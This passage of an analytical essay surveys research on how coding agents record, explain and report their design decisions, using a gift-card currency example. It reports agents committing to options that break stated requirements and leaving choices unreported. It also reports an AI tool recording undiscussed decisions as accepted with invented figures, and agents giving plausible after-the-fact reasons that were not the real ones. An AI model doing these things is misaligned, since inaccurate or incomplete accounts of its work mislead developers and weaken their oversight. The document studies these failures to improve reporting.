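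The last row of the table comes closest to measuring unreported choices. For example, one participant's code ranked reviewers alphabetically, and the participant did not mention it. Such gaps were less common with Aporia, but the difference could be chance. The Decision Bank holds what the programmer decided, so it omits any further choices the third agent makes while writing the code. Aporia can also record only decisions that a test can check, which excludes many rules about structure, such as reusing existing functions.

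### Recording choices with the code, or before it

Stetsenko proposes Lore, a format for commit messages in which the agent records its choices when it submits a change. His sample message, for a fix to users losing their sessions during long operations, contains information that a reviewer couldn't learn from the changed lines. It states a constraint (the login service offers no way to inspect a token) and two rejected alternatives: longer-lived tokens, which would violate the security policy, and renewing tokens on a timer, which could make two processes interfere with each other. It also includes a warning to later developers not to narrow the error handling without checking the login service first, and names a case that nobody tested.

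If the agent working on gift cards had weighed cents against dollars, its message could have included the line "Rejected: whole cents", and a senior developer would have objected at once. But if the agent never considered cents, it would have had nothing to write. Agents do sometimes consider the better option. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered a choice that met a requirement, then committed to one that did not, because of a preference the task had never stated. The agent made this decision before writing any code, so the finished program would not show the option it had rejected.

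Lore is still untested. Stetsenko suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one of them using Lore. The results would be hard to interpret, since any difference could be due to the teams rather than Lore.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) presents Sdlicit, a system that starts earlier, with a client's description of what they want. Sdlicit turns the description into a statement of work and guides an engineer through decision records one field at a time. One component challenges the engineer's assumptions. Sdlicit then derives requirements and example scenarios that refer back to the decisions.

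Krijgsman and colleagues evaluated Sdlicit only automatically, and switched off the component that asks the engineer questions because it needs a person to answer. Sdlicit's documents contained more than five times as many cross-references as documents written from a single prompt, but took 32 minutes to produce, compared with about one minute. Cross-references make it easier to trace a requirement to a decision, but they don't show that the decision is what the engineer or client intended.

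### Records drafted from meetings

A model can also draft records of decisions that people made in conversation. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) did this with transcripts of five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. In the system, also called GADR, a model extracts possible decisions from a transcript, criticises its own list, and revises it. The system then adds background from the web and from other projects' decision records, and writes each decision in Nygard's format.

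Four senior architects read the same transcripts and listed 23 decisions. GADR's 17 records covered about 18 of these, since one record can cover several. The architects also missed decisions that GADR had found and that two transcripts supported.

GADR's mistakes matter more than its omissions. It recorded some tentative ideas as accepted, including one for structuring a game, which the students had only discussed. A later developer, or an agent told to treat accepted records as binding, would follow a decision that nobody had made. Another record included a requirement that the game support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody in the meeting had mentioned these figures, which GADR had taken from another project's decision record.

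The 15 students who assessed the records agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 assessments and found the text clear and complete in 51. These results are encouraging, but a clear record can still contain an invented figure, and people who attended the meeting may not check every detail against the transcript.

### A plausible reason may not be the real one

Da Silva and Gama could find GADR's errors because they had a transcript of what people said. When an agent explains its own choice in a later session, there may be no comparable record to check the explanation against. Unlike the authors whom Parnas and Clements had in mind, the agent doesn't remember the decision, so it has to infer a reason much as a different model would.

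Krijgsman and colleagues' evaluation of Sdlicit shows that a model can justify decisions a team did not make. They gave Sdlicit the problems behind ten real decisions from Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft project, and had another model compare its answers with the developers' decisions. Four matched, and the judging model considered the other six different but justifiable. In eight cases, the alternatives Sdlicit listed had little in common with the ones the developers had considered. If a model can make a good case for several answers to the same problem, a convincing argument for the chosen one is weak evidence of why anyone chose it.

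In the online shop, the agent may have used dollars because much of the code it was trained on does. Konrad and colleagues think agents fall back on such habits when they have no explicit rules. If someone later asks for a decision record, the agent might write that it chose dollar amounts because staff can read them more easily in the database, even if no staff ever look there.

Reasons that an agent writes down while choosing are better evidence than reasons it writes afterwards, although they may leave out some of what influenced it. The record could state the source of each reason, such as "given by a developer" or "inferred by the agent from the code". Readers can check the choice and its consequences whatever the source, but knowing the source would help them decide which reasons to doubt.

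### When an agent should ask

If an agent asks before making a choice, a person can supply the real reason for it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such questions help on 100 tasks based on paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit before starting work. The table shows how often the finished software passed every test.

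| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The gain will probably be smaller in most projects. The tests run each program in a particular way, which an agent that cannot ask may be unable to learn. The agents had instructions to ask about such details, and the simulated client had all the answers and never lost patience.

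Asking the user more questions does not always help an agent. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) reports that removing details from bug reports lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Letting a model ask a simulated user for the missing details helped, but beyond a certain number of questions, success often stopped rising or fell, partly because the exchange filled up with irrelevant text. A small model trained for the study to ask useful, answerable questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. For example, a user can usually answer a question about which web address appears in an error message, but not one about the internal state of a cache.

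Agents have difficulty knowing which questions are necessary. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves what to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks about any difference in their behaviour, which leads to many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* describes a way to collect many possible questions and then filter them.

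Comparing behaviour would probably not have revealed the gift-card mistake. It also fails when a model has a strong habit, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did when they had no existing code to follow. Several programs from one model may then agree on a choice the team would reject.

Agents seem to ask for clarification more readily when they can see the possible answers. In Ji and colleagues' tasks, agents asked more often when the instruction identified the object less clearly, because they could list the candidates. The rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question.

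Every question takes up someone's attention. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may deserve approval, but a participant in the Aporia study admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. A reasonable policy would be for the agent to ask about choices that are hard to reverse and that the person can judge, and to make the other choices itself and report them. Under this policy, the agent would ask about the unit of money in a new table, because the unit is easy to change on the first day but hard to change once customers hold gift cards. The team would have to spell this policy out, since agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more damage.

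### Reports that people will read

When agents report every choice, people can miss the ones that matter. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a team that used agents to prove that the core of an operating system works correctly. The team found it infeasible to review all of the agents' implicit assumptions, especially when one agent coordinated many others. The design document described one problem, but it contained so many irrelevant details that the team had not read all of it. They learned of the problem only when an agent had to decide whether the project was finished. The team now often starts a fresh agent and asks it to explain the state of the project, the open problems and its plan, which can reveal a mistaken assumption.

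In the Aporia study, participants rated the short Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests. Da Silva and Gama likewise found that GADR's detailed records took more effort to review.

The layout of a report may matter as well as its length. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (*Atlas*, 2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents for scientific research, all of whom had trouble finding out what an agent had decided and why. In response, they built Atlas, which displays a long run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. In a comparison with an ordinary chat window, 14 participants reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and the work less demanding with Atlas. These results are self-reported, and the runs concerned research, not software design.

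For a change as small as the gift cards, two sentences at the top of the agent's final message might be enough:

> Decided without asking: `gift_cards.balance` holds dollars with two decimals. The alternative is whole cents, as in `price_cents`.

A developer who knows the rule could correct this in seconds. But the agent can name the alternative only if it has seen `price_cents` or thought of cents on its own.
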